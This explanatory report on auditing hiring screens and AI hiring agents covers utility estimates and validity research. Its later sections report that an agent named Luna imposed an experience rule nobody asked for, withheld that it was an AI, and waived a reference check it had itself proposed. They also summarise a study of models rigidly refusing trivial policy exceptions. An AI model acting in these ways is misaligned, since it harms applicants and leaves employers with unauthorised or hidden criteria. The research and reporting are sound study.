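A company can respond to biased managers by taking the decision away from them and hiring strictly by test score. *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2021) analyzes when that makes sense. In its model, the company sees hard information about each applicant, such as a test result, while a manager also forms a private impression in an interview. The company wants the best workers. The manager wants good workers too, but likes some applicants for reasons that don't benefit the company, or is good at judging social skills and gives them too much weight.

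A manager with full discretion hires some favorites who are not very good. If the manager has no discretion, the company hires everyone above a certain test score and misses people whose strengths appear only in the interview. The best policy is usually to give the manager limited discretion. The company sets the share of applicants that the manager may accept at each test result, and the manager chooses which ones. In an example from a 2019 draft of the paper, Frankel divides a test scored from 0 to 100 into four bands. The manager must accept none of the applicants in the lowest band, 10% of those in the next, 25% in the third and 50% in the highest.

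The company can get much the same result with a simpler instruction, which is to hire anyone as long as the average test score of those hired is at least, say, 70. A manager with four posts could then hire applicants who scored 95, 80, 65 and 40, because their average is exactly 70. A cut-off at 70 would exclude the last two, however well they interviewed. The average lets the manager hire an unusual applicant, but having to offset each low score with a high one discourages the manager from hiring people merely because he or she likes them.

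When quality, test results, impressions and biases all follow normal distributions (bell curves), the company should give the manager less freedom and rely more on the test if the manager is more biased or a worse judge. It should give the manager more freedom if the test is less informative. The best policy approaches a hard cut-off only when the test is almost perfect, the manager's impressions are almost uninformative, or the manager's preferences are almost unrelated to quality. Few employers that require a degree could claim that any of these conditions holds.

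The result applies better to the final choice than to the first cut. Frankel assumes that the manager forms an impression of every applicant effortlessly, and acknowledges that if this took effort, as it does with 1,000 applications, the company might use the test to decide whom to look at. Frankel also assumes that the company knows how test results relate to quality. An employer that has never compared its screening results with an outcome measure doesn't know this, so it can't set a sensible average or cut-off.

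### What false rejections cost the employer

An employer may reasonably doubt that all this work is worth the cost. If the hypothetical employer has 10 posts to fill and 75 qualified applicants left, it can still fill every post with someone who can do the job, so the screen seems to hurt only the people it rejected.

Whether the employer also loses depends on how much qualified people differ from one another. If the best of them are much better than the rest, choosing from 200 should produce better hires than choosing from 75. Personnel psychologists estimate such gains with the Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser formula, which Cabrera and Raju (2001), in *Utility Analysis*, trace to work by Brogden in 1949 that Cronbach and Gleser extended in 1965. With the length of employment included, as in *Continuous and monetary utility*, it reads:

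ΔU = N × T × r × SD × z − C

- ΔU is the gain in money from choosing by interview instead of picking people at random from the same pool.
- N is the number of people hired.
- T is the number of years they stay, on average.
- r is the interview's validity, here the correlation between interview scores and the value of people's later work. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the scores predict perfectly.
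- SD is the standard deviation of performance in money per year. It is roughly the difference in value between an average employee and one who does better than 84% of colleagues.
- z is the average interview score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the average of the pool.
- C is the total cost of the interviews.

The size of the pool affects z. If scores follow a normal distribution and the employer hires from the top down, z equals h/p, where p is the share of the pool hired and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the lowest score among those hired. Hiring 10 from 200 gives p = 0.05, h = 0.103 and z = 2.06. Hiring 10 from 75 gives p = 0.133, h = 0.215 and z = 1.61.

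If the six rules reject qualified people at random, the 75 are on average as good as the 200. If the interview also has a validity of 0.4, a standard deviation of performance is worth $20,000 a year, and people stay for two years, each unit of z is worth 10 hires × 2 years × 0.4 × $20,000 = $160,000. Before interview costs, choosing from 200 is worth about $330,000 more than picking at random, and choosing from 75 is worth about $258,000 more. The screen costs the employer the difference, about $72,000, or $3,600 per hire per year.

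The estimate depends on the quality of its inputs, and the value of performance is the hardest one to obtain. One method that Cabrera and Raju describe asks supervisors to estimate the yearly dollar value of the work of employees at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles, then averages the two gaps between adjacent values. Supervisors often disagree widely about these values. A quicker method takes 40% of average salary as a low estimate and 70% as a high one. For a job that pays $50,000, the low estimate is $20,000 and the high estimate is $35,000, which raises the loss to about $126,000.

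Other corrections reduce the $72,000 loss. The employer spends part of any extra output on materials and bonuses, pays tax on the profit, and has to wait for the money. If variable costs take 20%, tax takes 25% and the employer discounts future gains at 10% a year, the loss falls to about $37,000. A validity of 0.4 may also be too high, because it is harder to predict differences among people who are all qualified than among applicants in general. Halving the validity halves the loss. Declined offers, which the formula leaves out, increase the loss. If half of the offers are declined at random, the employer has to go further down its list, which lowers the expected quality of its hires more with 75 candidates than with 200, and the uncorrected loss rises to about $84,000.

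The estimate depends most on the assumption that the rules reject qualified applicants at random. If the rules favored the better qualified applicants, even slightly, the 75 who remained would be better on average than the whole qualified group. By the same formula, a combined validity of about 0.18 among qualified applicants would cancel the loss. If the rules tended to reject the strongest people, such as those with unusual careers, the loss would exceed $72,000. The employer can't tell which is true without checking the rules against its aim.

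The employer does not know which 125 of the 888 rejected applicants are qualified, and a loss of $72,000 would justify interviewing all of them only if each interview cost less than $81. Interviewing only the 229 near misses is a better prospect, because the 80 qualified people among them would give the employer 155 to choose from. If the interviewers can recognize who is unqualified, this would recover about $54,000 of the loss and be worthwhile as long as each interview cost less than about $237.

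The loss can also be close to zero. An employer with one post instead of ten would lose only about $5,000 over the two years. Cabrera and Raju note that the process on an assembly line leaves workers little room to differ, so a better worker produces about as much as an average one. If a standard deviation in performance is worth $1,000 a year, the employer with ten posts loses about $3,600. If that employer chooses among the survivors by an interview that predicts nothing, the loss under the formula is zero, because 10 people picked at random from 75 are as good on average as 10 picked at random from 200. In that case, it would do better to fix its interview first.

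Scarce skills have the opposite effect. Suppose only 27 of the 1,000 applicants were qualified. The six rules would leave about 10 for the 10 posts, so the interviewers would have nobody to choose between. Texas Wesleyan University's *Usefulness of Selection Devices* states that selection has no value when there are as many openings as applicants. The loss would be about $160,000, more than twice the earlier figure, even though the screen rejected far fewer qualified people. With 20 qualified applicants, only seven or eight would pass the screen, and the employer would have to leave two or three posts empty or fill them with people who can't do the job. The formula does not cover that loss, because it assumes that the employer fills every post with someone from the pool.

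One in three job openings closes without a hire, according to Greenhouse, although the figure does not separate openings for which the employer found nobody suitable from those it cancelled. An employer that can't fill a job while its screening rules reject most applicants has the strongest financial reason to audit those rules.

The objection is right that applicants bear much of the harm. The employer hires 10 people with or without the rules, so its screen shifts chances from some qualified applicants to others. Without the rules, each of the 200 would have an average chance of 5%. With them, 75 people have a chance of 13% and 125 have none. At a single employer, that is a small loss to each person, but someone with a gap in employment may be rejected by every employer that uses the same rule. The formula doesn't count this harm. An employer that cares about it for its own sake has to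 include it in the statement of its aim, or an audit against that aim will leave it out.

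## Checking each criterion against the employer's aim

An auditor who knows what results the employer wants can check whether each screening rule helps find people who will produce them. The auditor first needs a complete list of the rules. Few employers have one, because recruiters, managers and vendors add rules in different places.

### Listing the rules in force

The list of criteria should come from the software's settings, because a job posting may describe a criterion as "preferred" when the software requires it. The list should cover knockout questions, keyword filters, cut-offs, weights and any qualifications that an agent proposed and a recruiter accepted. It should also include vendor defaults, because these settings can reject applicants even though nobody at the employer chose the settings.

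The auditor can check whether the list of screening rules is complete by applying it to past applications and comparing the results with the software's decisions. Suppose an employer hiring for a call centre uses six rules, but its recruiters remember only five. Those five would pass 151 of the 1,000 applicants, but the software passed 112. The auditor looks into the 39 extra rejections and finds the sixth rule, a vendor default that rejects any résumé with a match score below 50.

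The auditor then records who set each rule, what it stands for and what evidence supports it.

| Rule | Who set it | What it stands for | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | HR, copied from an old posting | Persistence, clear writing | None on file |
| Three years in a similar post | Hiring manager | Ability to handle calls with little training | Manager's experience |
| No employment gap over six months | A recruiter who has left | Up-to-date skills | None on file |
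| "CRM" appears in the résumé | Recruiter | Experience with customer-record software | Job analysis lists the skill, not the word |
| Has used the company's call software | Team leader | Less training | Job analysis says new staff learn it in two days |
| Match score of at least 50 | Vendor default | Unknown | None on file |

Filling in the table can settle some cases. The team leader's rule screens for a skill that new staff learn in two days, so it fails the usual test of whether they need the skill on their first day. The CRM rule is a proxy for something the job does require, but a question on the application form would check for it better than a keyword.

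Another quick check is to count how many of the employer's good current staff would fail each rule. A large number is strong evidence against the rule, but a small number means little if the employer already applied the rule when hiring those staff.

### Counting what each rule rejects

A rejection log can mislead an auditor if the software records only the first rule that each applicant fails, because the rules at the top of the list then account for most of the logged rejections. Each of the hypothetical employer's six rules would reject 350 of the 1,000 applicants if it ran alone, including 30 qualified and 320 unqualified applicants. When the rules run in sequence, the first still rejects 350, but the last rejects only about 40 of the applicants who remain. The log would make the first rule look almost nine times as strict as the last, although they are equally strict.

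The auditor should therefore run every rule on every application, using a copy of the data, and save all six results for each person. The auditor can then count the people who fail each rule and the people who fail only that rule. The second count is how many more people would pass if the employer dropped that rule and kept the others. In the example, it is about 38 for each rule.

Counting the applicants who fail both rules in a pair shows whether the rules overlap. In the example, where the rules are independent, about 133 applicants would fail both rules in any pair. If the count were close to 350, the two rules would be near-duplicates, and dropping one would change little. If it were close to zero, each rule would reject people whom the other accepts, as in the factory that wanted both long experience on old machines and programming skill. Near-duplicates need care because hardly anyone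 fails only one of them, so each looks harmless in the counts even if the pair rejects hundreds of people.

These counts show how much a rule matters, but the auditor also needs evidence linking the criterion to performance to judge whether the rule rejects the right people.

### What a validity coefficient means

Researchers usually report that link as a validity coefficient, the correlation between people's results on a criterion and a measure of their work, most often a supervisor's rating. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants will do the better work 50% of the time at a validity of 0, 56% at 0.2 and 63% at 0.4.

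Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, argue that it is misleading to square the coefficient to get the share of differences in performance that a criterion "explains". A free test with a validity of 0.40 is worth twice as much to the employer as one with a validity of 0.20, but squaring gives 0.16 and 0.04, which makes the better test look four times as good.

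Published coefficients usually include two corrections. The first is for unreliable ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, which lowers the correlation, so researchers divide it by the square root of the ratings' reliability. At a reliability of 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.39. The second is for range restriction. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, its staff have similar scores, and the test predicts less well among them than it would among applicants.

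Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction. The correction factors came from studies that tested applicants and later measured the performance of those hired. But about 80% of studies tested existing employees, who had generally been hired by other means, so their scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' scores. Sackett and colleagues left out the correction where they saw no sound basis for it, and most of the validity estimates fell. Their 2023 follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, lists the new values alongside those from Schmidt and Hunter's widely cited 1998 summary.

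| Criterion | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Middle 80% of settings | Bets won at the 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 | 56% |
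| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a common scale. In a work sample, the applicant does a piece of the job, such as handling a mock complaint. The range for structured interviews is wide, so an employer can't assume its own interviews will reach 0.42. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer also compare the low ends of the ranges, where work samples do slightly better than structured interviews.

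### The dispute over the new estimates

Other specialists in the field objected to the new figures. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) identified conditions under which range restriction has a real effect even in studies of existing employees. A second reply, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023), pointed to older reviews that found similar validities in studies of applicants and of employees, which suggests that restriction is about as severe in both. It also argued that restriction depends on the criterion. Employees' scores spread about 90% as widely as applicants' on personality tests, but closer to 70% as widely on cognitive tests.

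Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that it favors correction whenever the necessary information exists. Most studies don't report how the employer chose the employees, and the team considers the conditions for severe restriction uncommon. In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* (2025), Bobko, Roth and colleagues object that the new ranking compares some values corrected for range restriction with others that are not, so a gap between two criteria may come from the corrections. They add that the list mixes methods, such as interviews, with qualities that interviews may measure, such as cognitive ability.

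These objections make it unsafe to conclude that structured interviews predict better than cognitive tests, but they do little to support the criteria employers commonly use as knockout rules. If the range of years of experience were as restricted among employees as the range of cognitive scores is, the standard correction would raise the correlation between experience and job performance only from 0.07 to about 0.10. Even Schmidt and Hunter's estimate was just 0.18.

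Most of the stronger criteria on Sackett and colleagues' list test people on something close to the job, but many are hard to use for initial screening. Few employers could hold 1,000 structured interviews. Work samples and job knowledge tests suit applicants who already know the work, so they are little use to employers that train new staff from scratch. An employer can still use a weak rule to reduce the number of applications, but it should not treat that rule as a substitute for the better evidence that comes later.

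### Education, experience and employment gaps

*Does education level matter?* (2009), a post on a blog about employment tests, reports that Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of education level at 0.10. Ng and Feldman (2009) combined nearly 300 studies and found a correlation of 0.09 with supervisors' ratings, yet concluded that education has "quite robust validity" as a screening device. The post disputes that conclusion, partly because the two readings rely on different outcomes. Education level correlated at 0.24 with objective measures of performance, 0.25 with ratings of creativity and −0.22 with absence from work, but −0.03 with performance in training.

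The employer's aim therefore affects whether education should count. A call centre whose main problem is absent staff has some reason to give credit for education, but one that wants people who will do well in training has none. Ng and Feldman studied the level of education and did not compare types of degree, so their averages are little help in judging the value of a nursing degree for a nurse. The averages also do not justify rejecting everyone below a particular level.

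The most relevant evidence on experience comes from *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019), which used 81 samples of workers to study experience gained before joining an employer. Earlier research had often measured how long people had been in their current job, which an employer can't observe in an applicant.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Corrected correlation with prior experience |
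|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 44 | 11,785 | 0.06 |
| Performance in training | 21 | 8,176 | 0.11 |
| Leaving the employer | 32 | 11,676 | 0.00 |

Restricting the analysis to experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations raised the correlation with job performance only to 0.07. However, experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started the job, and experience with specific tasks predicted performance in training, though each finding is based on few studies. An employer that needs someone to take calls unaided on the first morning therefore has a better case for an experience rule than one that wants good work over several years.

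The researchers offer two explanations in an article for LSE's business blog. Time in a job doesn't show how well the person did it, and jobs with the same title can be very different across organizations. They think employers who screen on experience are probably rejecting people who would perform well. In one analysis they cite, over 80% of online job advertisements required or preferred experience, including many for entry-level jobs.

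Sackett and colleagues don't list employment gaps among their 25 criteria. The findings on experience still weaken one argument for rejecting people with gaps, because if several extra years of work barely predict performance, missing one year should not matter much. A gap could indicate something else, such as repeated dismissals, but its length alone doesn't show that. An employer that wants to keep a rule against gaps needs evidence from its own hires.

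The six rules in the running example are better than many real ones. Each passes 85% of qualified applicants and 60% of the others, which is a correlation of about 0.21 with being qualified. An equally strict rule with a correlation of about 0.08, closer to the published figures for experience and education, would pass about 72% of the qualified and 63% of the others. Six independent rules of that kind would reject 172 of the 200 qualified applicants. They would pass the other 28 along with 50 of the 800 unqualified applicants, so only 36% of those who passed would be qualified. The comparison is rough because the published figures concern degrees of performance, not a division into qualified and unqualified.

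### What happened when employers dropped degree requirements

Removing a weak rule from a job posting may not change who gets hired. In *Skills-Based Hiring*, Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024) followed about 11,300 roles for which large US firms had dropped a degree requirement in 2014 or later, counting each occupation at each employer as one role. They matched job advertisements with a database of 65 million workers' career histories and compared the people hired before and after each change, using similar roles at similar firms as a benchmark.

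In roles where firms dropped the degree requirement, the share of hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points on average. But firms had dropped it in only 3.6% of roles, so the researchers estimated that the change opened jobs to about 97,000 extra workers without degrees in 2023, fewer than 1 in 700 of that year's 77 million hires.

Firms varied widely around the average. Some 37%, including Walmart and Apple, made a lasting change and hired about 18% more people without degrees into those roles. Another 45%, including Bank of America and Amazon, hired much the same mix of people as before. The remaining 18%, including Nike and Uber, made early gains and then lost them. The researchers think hiring managers kept using degrees to compare candidates after firms dropped the requirement from postings. The unchanged firms had also started with somewhat more hires without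 degrees, so they may have had less room to change. Career histories record who was hired but not who applied, so the data can't distinguish managers' preference for graduates from a shortage of other applicants.

In these roles, 58% of workers without degrees remained after two years, compared with 48% of their colleagues with degrees. This somewhat supports dropping the requirement, but it doesn't show that the two groups worked equally well. Managers who still preferred graduates may have hired only the most impressive people without degrees. Those workers also received an estimated 25% pay rise when they moved into the role, which gave them a good reason to stay.

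An auditor who recommends dropping a degree rule should also check the later hiring stages. If applicants without degrees now pass the screen but rarely get past the first interview, the employer still has the rule in practice.

### The applicants who fail one rule

The hypothetical employer doesn't know which of its rules are weak, but it can count how many rules each applicant meets. The rejected applicants who meet the most rules are the most likely to be qualified.

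| Rules met | Qualified | Others | Qualified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 75 | 37 | 67% |
| Five | 80 | 149 | 35% |
| Four | 35 | 249 | 12% |
| Three or fewer | 10 | 365 | 3% |

A recruiter with time for a second look should start with the near misses, because only 45 of the other 659 rejected applicants (about 7%) are qualified.

If the employer passes anyone who meets at least five rules, it gets 75 + 80 = 155 qualified applicants and 37 + 149 = 186 others. Interviews rise from 112 to 341. Choosing 10 people from 155 qualified applicants instead of 75 raises their average interview score (z) from 1.61 to 1.95. By the utility formula, that gain is worth 0.34 × $160,000, or about $54,000. The extra 229 interviews are therefore worthwhile if each costs less than about $240.

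A short structured call could well cost less than that, but a half-day visit with three managers would not. The calculation assumes a validity of 0.4, close to the average for structured interviews. For unstructured interviews, whose validity Sackett and colleagues estimate at 0.19, the break-even cost falls to about $110.

Also interviewing applicants who meet four rules adds 284 interviews but only 35 qualified people. Those interviews would pay off only if each cost less than about $50. The employer could instead give this group a cheap work-sample test and interview those who do well.

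The looser screen is worse if the employer can't increase the number of interviews. Suppose it has time for only 112. Under the strict screen, 75 of the people interviewed would be qualified, compared with only about 51 if the employer picked 112 at random from the 341 who pass the looser screen. An employer with a fixed number of interviews should first interview the applicants who meet all six rules, then the near misses if time remains.

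Some rules will be better than others, so the auditor should group the near misses by the rule they failed. If applicants who failed only the gap rule look much stronger on paper than those who failed only the experience rule, the employer should reconsider the gap rule first. Reading applications gives only a hint, so the employer needs to follow up on some of these applicants to check that impression.

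### Keep, loosen, turn into points or drop

A knockout rule is worth keeping if the person must meet it on the first day and nothing else in an application could make up for failing it. A delivery driver, for example, must be able to drive, and being good with customers can't make up for not being able to. Saving effort is a weaker reason to keep a rule. A rule that removes 350 applications with almost no work saves a lot of reading, but the employer should weigh that saving against the qualified people it loses.

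Loosening makes sense when a rule measures something useful but sets an arbitrary cutoff. The call centre could accept one year of experience instead of three, or count any work with customers. Before choosing a new cutoff, the auditor should count how many more applicants each option would admit. The finding that experience matters most at the start of a job gives some support for requiring a little experience, but not three years.

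Points work better than knockout rules when a strength in one area can offset a weakness in another. The simplest version gives one point per rule and passes anyone who meets at least five of the six. It passes 155 qualified applicants and 186 others, far more than the 89 and 62 who would pass if the employer dropped one rule and kept the other five as knockouts.

Equal points are a reasonable start, but an employer with better data can give the criteria different weights. Validity alone is a poor guide to those weights, because two criteria may measure the same thing. Sackett and colleagues combined six common predictors, including structured interviews, cognitive tests and the personality trait conscientiousness. The combination had a validity of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for the best single predictor. Conscientiousness alone has a validity of 0.21, but its best weight in the combination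 was about zero, because the other predictors already captured what it could predict.

Scoring with points also keeps information that a low cut-off discards. If an employer uses a good test only to reject the bottom few percent, it treats everyone else as equal and loses most of the test's benefit. Published validities describe scores used across their whole range, so an employer can't assume they hold for a string of pass-or-fail rules. Oh and colleagues note that firms increasingly select in stages to save time and money, while the usual corrections assume strengths can offset weaknesses.

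The employer should drop a rule if nobody can say what quality it is meant to indicate, if new staff quickly learn what it tests, or if another rule already tests the same thing. In the call centre, the rule about the company's own software is an obvious one to drop, and so is the match score unless the vendor can show what it predicts. Until the vendor answers, recruiters could still use the score to decide which applications to read first.

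Legal requirements remain knockout rules and don't earn points, because experience can't make up for a missing license that the law requires. The auditor should still record which law applies and compare it with the question on the form. If the law requires a license by the first day of work, a question that rejects applicants who don't have one yet is stricter than the law.

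## Instructing an AI agent and deciding who may make exceptions

An ordinary knockout rule compares a field on the application form with a fixed value, so "36 months or more" needs no interpretation. An AI hiring agent that reads "three years in a similar post" has to decide which posts are similar, and whether two years of half-time work count as two years or one. It makes these decisions for every applicant, but the employer usually sees only whether each applicant passed.

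Roy and colleagues distinguish interpreting evidence from changing a rule. Suppose a job requires inventory management and a sergeant writes that she ran a supply depot. An agent that counts this as inventory experience is interpreting her résumé. If it passes an applicant who has never managed stock, on the grounds that the rest of the application is impressive, it has waived the requirement. Employers use language models instead of keyword filters because they want résumés interpreted. Waiving a requirement takes authority, which the employer may have given to one person in HR or to nobody.

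An agent may also write rules of its own, especially if the employer gives it a goal and leaves the method open.

### The shop run by Luna

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Luna had a corporate card, internet access, $100,000 and an instruction to open a store and make a profit. It posted the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, and offered some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

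The instruction to make a profit didn't mention retail experience, so Luna seems to have added that rule itself. Prior experience barely predicts how well people do a job, but a new shop run by an AI agent has a better reason than most employers to require it, because the agent can't stand at the till and show a beginner what to do. Nobody at Andon Labs had to justify the requirement before it excluded the students.

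Luna also decided whether to tell applicants that they were dealing with an AI, which most employers would treat as a matter of company policy. It did not always tell them unless they asked, and explained that being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it would put good applicants off. It also missed requirements that a person would find too obvious to write down. For example, when the storefront needed painting, it tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan.

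One of the people Luna hired was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an employee handbook that called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. Andon Labs said the handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory (The Star, *A real-life Terminator*, 2026), and Luna kept forgiving the lateness. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the worker also went ahead with a snack run on the company card after Luna had withdrawn its approval.

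In August, Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna found the handbook but at first proposed only a verbal warning, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing an article in The Decoder. After a researcher pointed out that the worker had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning, Luna went through the whole history and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

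Accounts differ on which Anthropic model Luna was using. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have switched models between April and August. If so, the model that recommended the dismissal was not the one that did the hiring.

### What one bad hire can show

Luna rejected curious students for lack of experience and hired someone who couldn't arrive on time. That doesn't prove it screened badly, because nobody knows how the students would have done. They might have been punctual and good with customers, or they might have left after a month when the novelty wore off. The shop would have had to hire some of them to find out.

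The bad hire alone is also weak evidence. Luna had hired three people before the dismissal, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026). If an ordinary hiring process goes wrong one time in ten, the chance of at least one failure in three hires is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so a careful human manager could easily have had the same result.

The worker's lateness is also a contaminated outcome measure, because it depends on how the shop was run as well as on who was hired. A colleague told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". Someone who is late three shifts out of four under that kind of manager might be on time under one who objects on the second morning. (The colleague also said that the worker was unreliable and strange to work with, so management was probably not the whole explanation.)

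The case establishes only that an agent with a broad goal will set a hiring criterion without being asked, and that an agent can lose a rule it has written.

The experiment had protections that an ordinary employer might not copy. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the shop's staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. These protections did not extend to rejected applicants. People reviewed the dismissal before it took effect, but none of the accounts mentions anyone reviewing the students' rejections.

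### The same decisions put to seven models

Andon Labs then replayed the dismissal three times with each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, according to TechFeed, and the more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. Andon Labs later added GPT-4o, an older model with a reputation for agreeing too readily with users, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

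Three replays are too few to tell much about any one model. A model that recommends dismissal half the time has a one-in-eight chance of not recommending it in any of the three.

Luna had moved quickly to replace the dismissed worker, and recommended a candidate who had missed the first scheduled interview and may have been underqualified. In all 21 replays of the hiring decision, the models also recommended hiring the candidate and treated a long string of short jobs as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded the models what the dismissed worker had done, they recommended checking references before hiring in 18 of the 21 replays.

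Luna couldn't reach any of the referees. It gave the candidate a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring them, as happened in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs then made one confirmed reference a condition of the job. Nobody could confirm one, so the candidate didn't get the job.

All 21 readings are of a single candidate, so they can't show how often models hire too readily, and their agreement is weak evidence that the candidate was good. They do suggest that a model's decision depends heavily on the text it is given. The employer's recent trouble with an unreliable worker was highly relevant to the next hire, but the models took it into account only after someone put it in the prompt. Most of them also asked for a reference check and then dropped it when it became inconvenient, which for a recruiter would mean waiving a requirement without permission.

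### Stereotypes from early results

An agent that learns from its own hires can acquire unwritten criteria. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago reported in 2026 that language models formed stereotypes about invented groups after early feedback on some members, even though the groups were equally able. The models could not have learned these stereotypes from their training data because the groups were invented.

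Suppose 70% of the people in each of two groups would do a job well, and an AI agent hires one person from each. The chance that one succeeds and the other fails is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If that happens and the agent then always hires from the group with the better record, it never hires from the other group again. The favored group's success rate settles near 70%, while the other group's stays at zero after a single hire, because the agent gets no more results that could correct it.

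The groups in an employer's files could be graduates of a certain college, people from a certain firm or people who write their résumés in a certain style. If an agent sees how its hires turn out, the employer needs either to bar it from using those results to judge later applicants or to deliberately keep hiring from groups with poor early records. The employer should also ask whether the agent keeps notes between applications, because an auditor who lists the rules from the software's settings will miss any criterion stored only in the agent's memory.

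### Models that hold to a stated limit

Luna bent its own rules too easily, but an experiment with older models found that they followed rules too rigidly. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave people and models the same everyday decisions, each with a stated policy and a case that broke it. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and spend no more than $10, but the shop charges more. The price ranged from $10.01 to $25 across six versions. The experiment used ten such scenarios, including one about a university that admits students by test score, each in six versions.

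The researchers recruited 303 people in the United States. Each person responded to all ten scenarios, with the severity of the breach chosen at random, so about 50 people saw each version. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta responded to every version between five and 1,000 times, depending on what the model cost to run. All answers had to be yes or no.

When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% of people bought it, while the models almost always refused. People also considered how far a request went past the limit. When a customer lived 15 miles outside a delivery area, 90.6% of people refused the order, but when the customer lived a hundredth of a mile outside, 59.6% accepted it. The models mostly refused both orders. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

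In hiring, an applicant who is a month short of the required experience is comparable to the one-cent flour. An agent that behaves as these models did would reject that person and write a tidy explanation.

Prompting the models to reason more did little to bring their decisions closer to people's. When DiSorbo and colleagues told some of them to reason as consequentialists or in terms of virtue, their responses used those terms to justify the same refusals. GPT-4o's stated reason was that paying the extra cent could upset the friend and damage trust. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate and people's from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6. Further training on people's answers worked much better.

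| Model | Further training for each scenario | Average gap from people's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 42.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 303 yes-or-no answers | 29.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 50 answers with reasons | 15.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 37.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 303 yes-or-no answers | 16.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 303 answers with reasons | 21.9 points |

The training carried over to scenarios the models had not seen, with average gaps of 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An employer that has kept records of its recruiters' decisions and reasons could try the same training, but it would also teach the model the recruiters' mistakes.

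These results are weaker evidence about hiring agents in late 2026 than they appear. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and in tests by Roy and colleagues, MiniMax-M3 readily shortlisted an applicant who lacked three required qualifications. The participants were members of the public, and DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may follow policy more closely. The yes-or-no format also ruled out asking someone, which is the most sensible answer in many real cases. Most importantly, the experiment measured whether models decide as people do. Employers need to know whether exceptions lead to better hires, and people's willingness to make exceptions isn't enough to show that they do.

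Luna's leniency and the older models' strictness are less contradictory than they look. In the experiment, the prompt stated the policy a line or two above the case that broke it. Luna had the worker's latest message in front of it, but its handbook was somewhere in months of stored notes. In both situations, the model had little information about the rule's purpose or importance.

### Whether exceptions improve hiring

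The argument for exceptions is that nobody can write a rule for every case. Economists make the same point about contracts, which can't specify what each side owes in every situation, so somebody has to use judgment when an unforeseen one comes up. A rule against employment gaps, written to screen out idle people, will sooner or later also screen out a nurse who spent a year looking after her father, unless someone can make an exception.

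The argument against exceptions is that the people making them may choose worse candidates than the rule would. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who could override a hiring test's recommendations, and found that those who overrode it more often made hires who stayed for less time. If the managers had been spotting strengths that the test missed, their hires should have stayed at least as long. The result fits Frankel's model, in which managers' decisions reflect both their private impressions of candidates and preferences that don't benefit the company. Roy and colleagues cite the 2018 study as a reason for organizations to think carefully about who gets to make exceptions.

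How far this applies depends on the screening rule the manager is overriding. Managers are unlikely to improve on a test that predicts how long people stay, and each override discards some information, but a keyword rule that nobody can explain contains little information to lose. Length of stay is also not every employer's main aim. An employer that repeats the comparison on its own managers should account for differences in the applicants available to each one, because a manager who is short of good applicants will make more exceptions and may lose more staff for the same reason.

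The reviewer's skill also matters in the running example, where the hypothetical employer has 229 near misses, 80 of them qualified. Suppose a recruiter reads all 229 and waives the failed rule for 70% of the qualified applicants and 30% of the others. That adds 56 qualified applicants and 45 others to the interview list, so 55% of the waivers go to qualified people. A recruiter who grants the same 101 waivers because of a shared hobby or a nice layout will do no better than chance, and only about 35 will go to qualified people.

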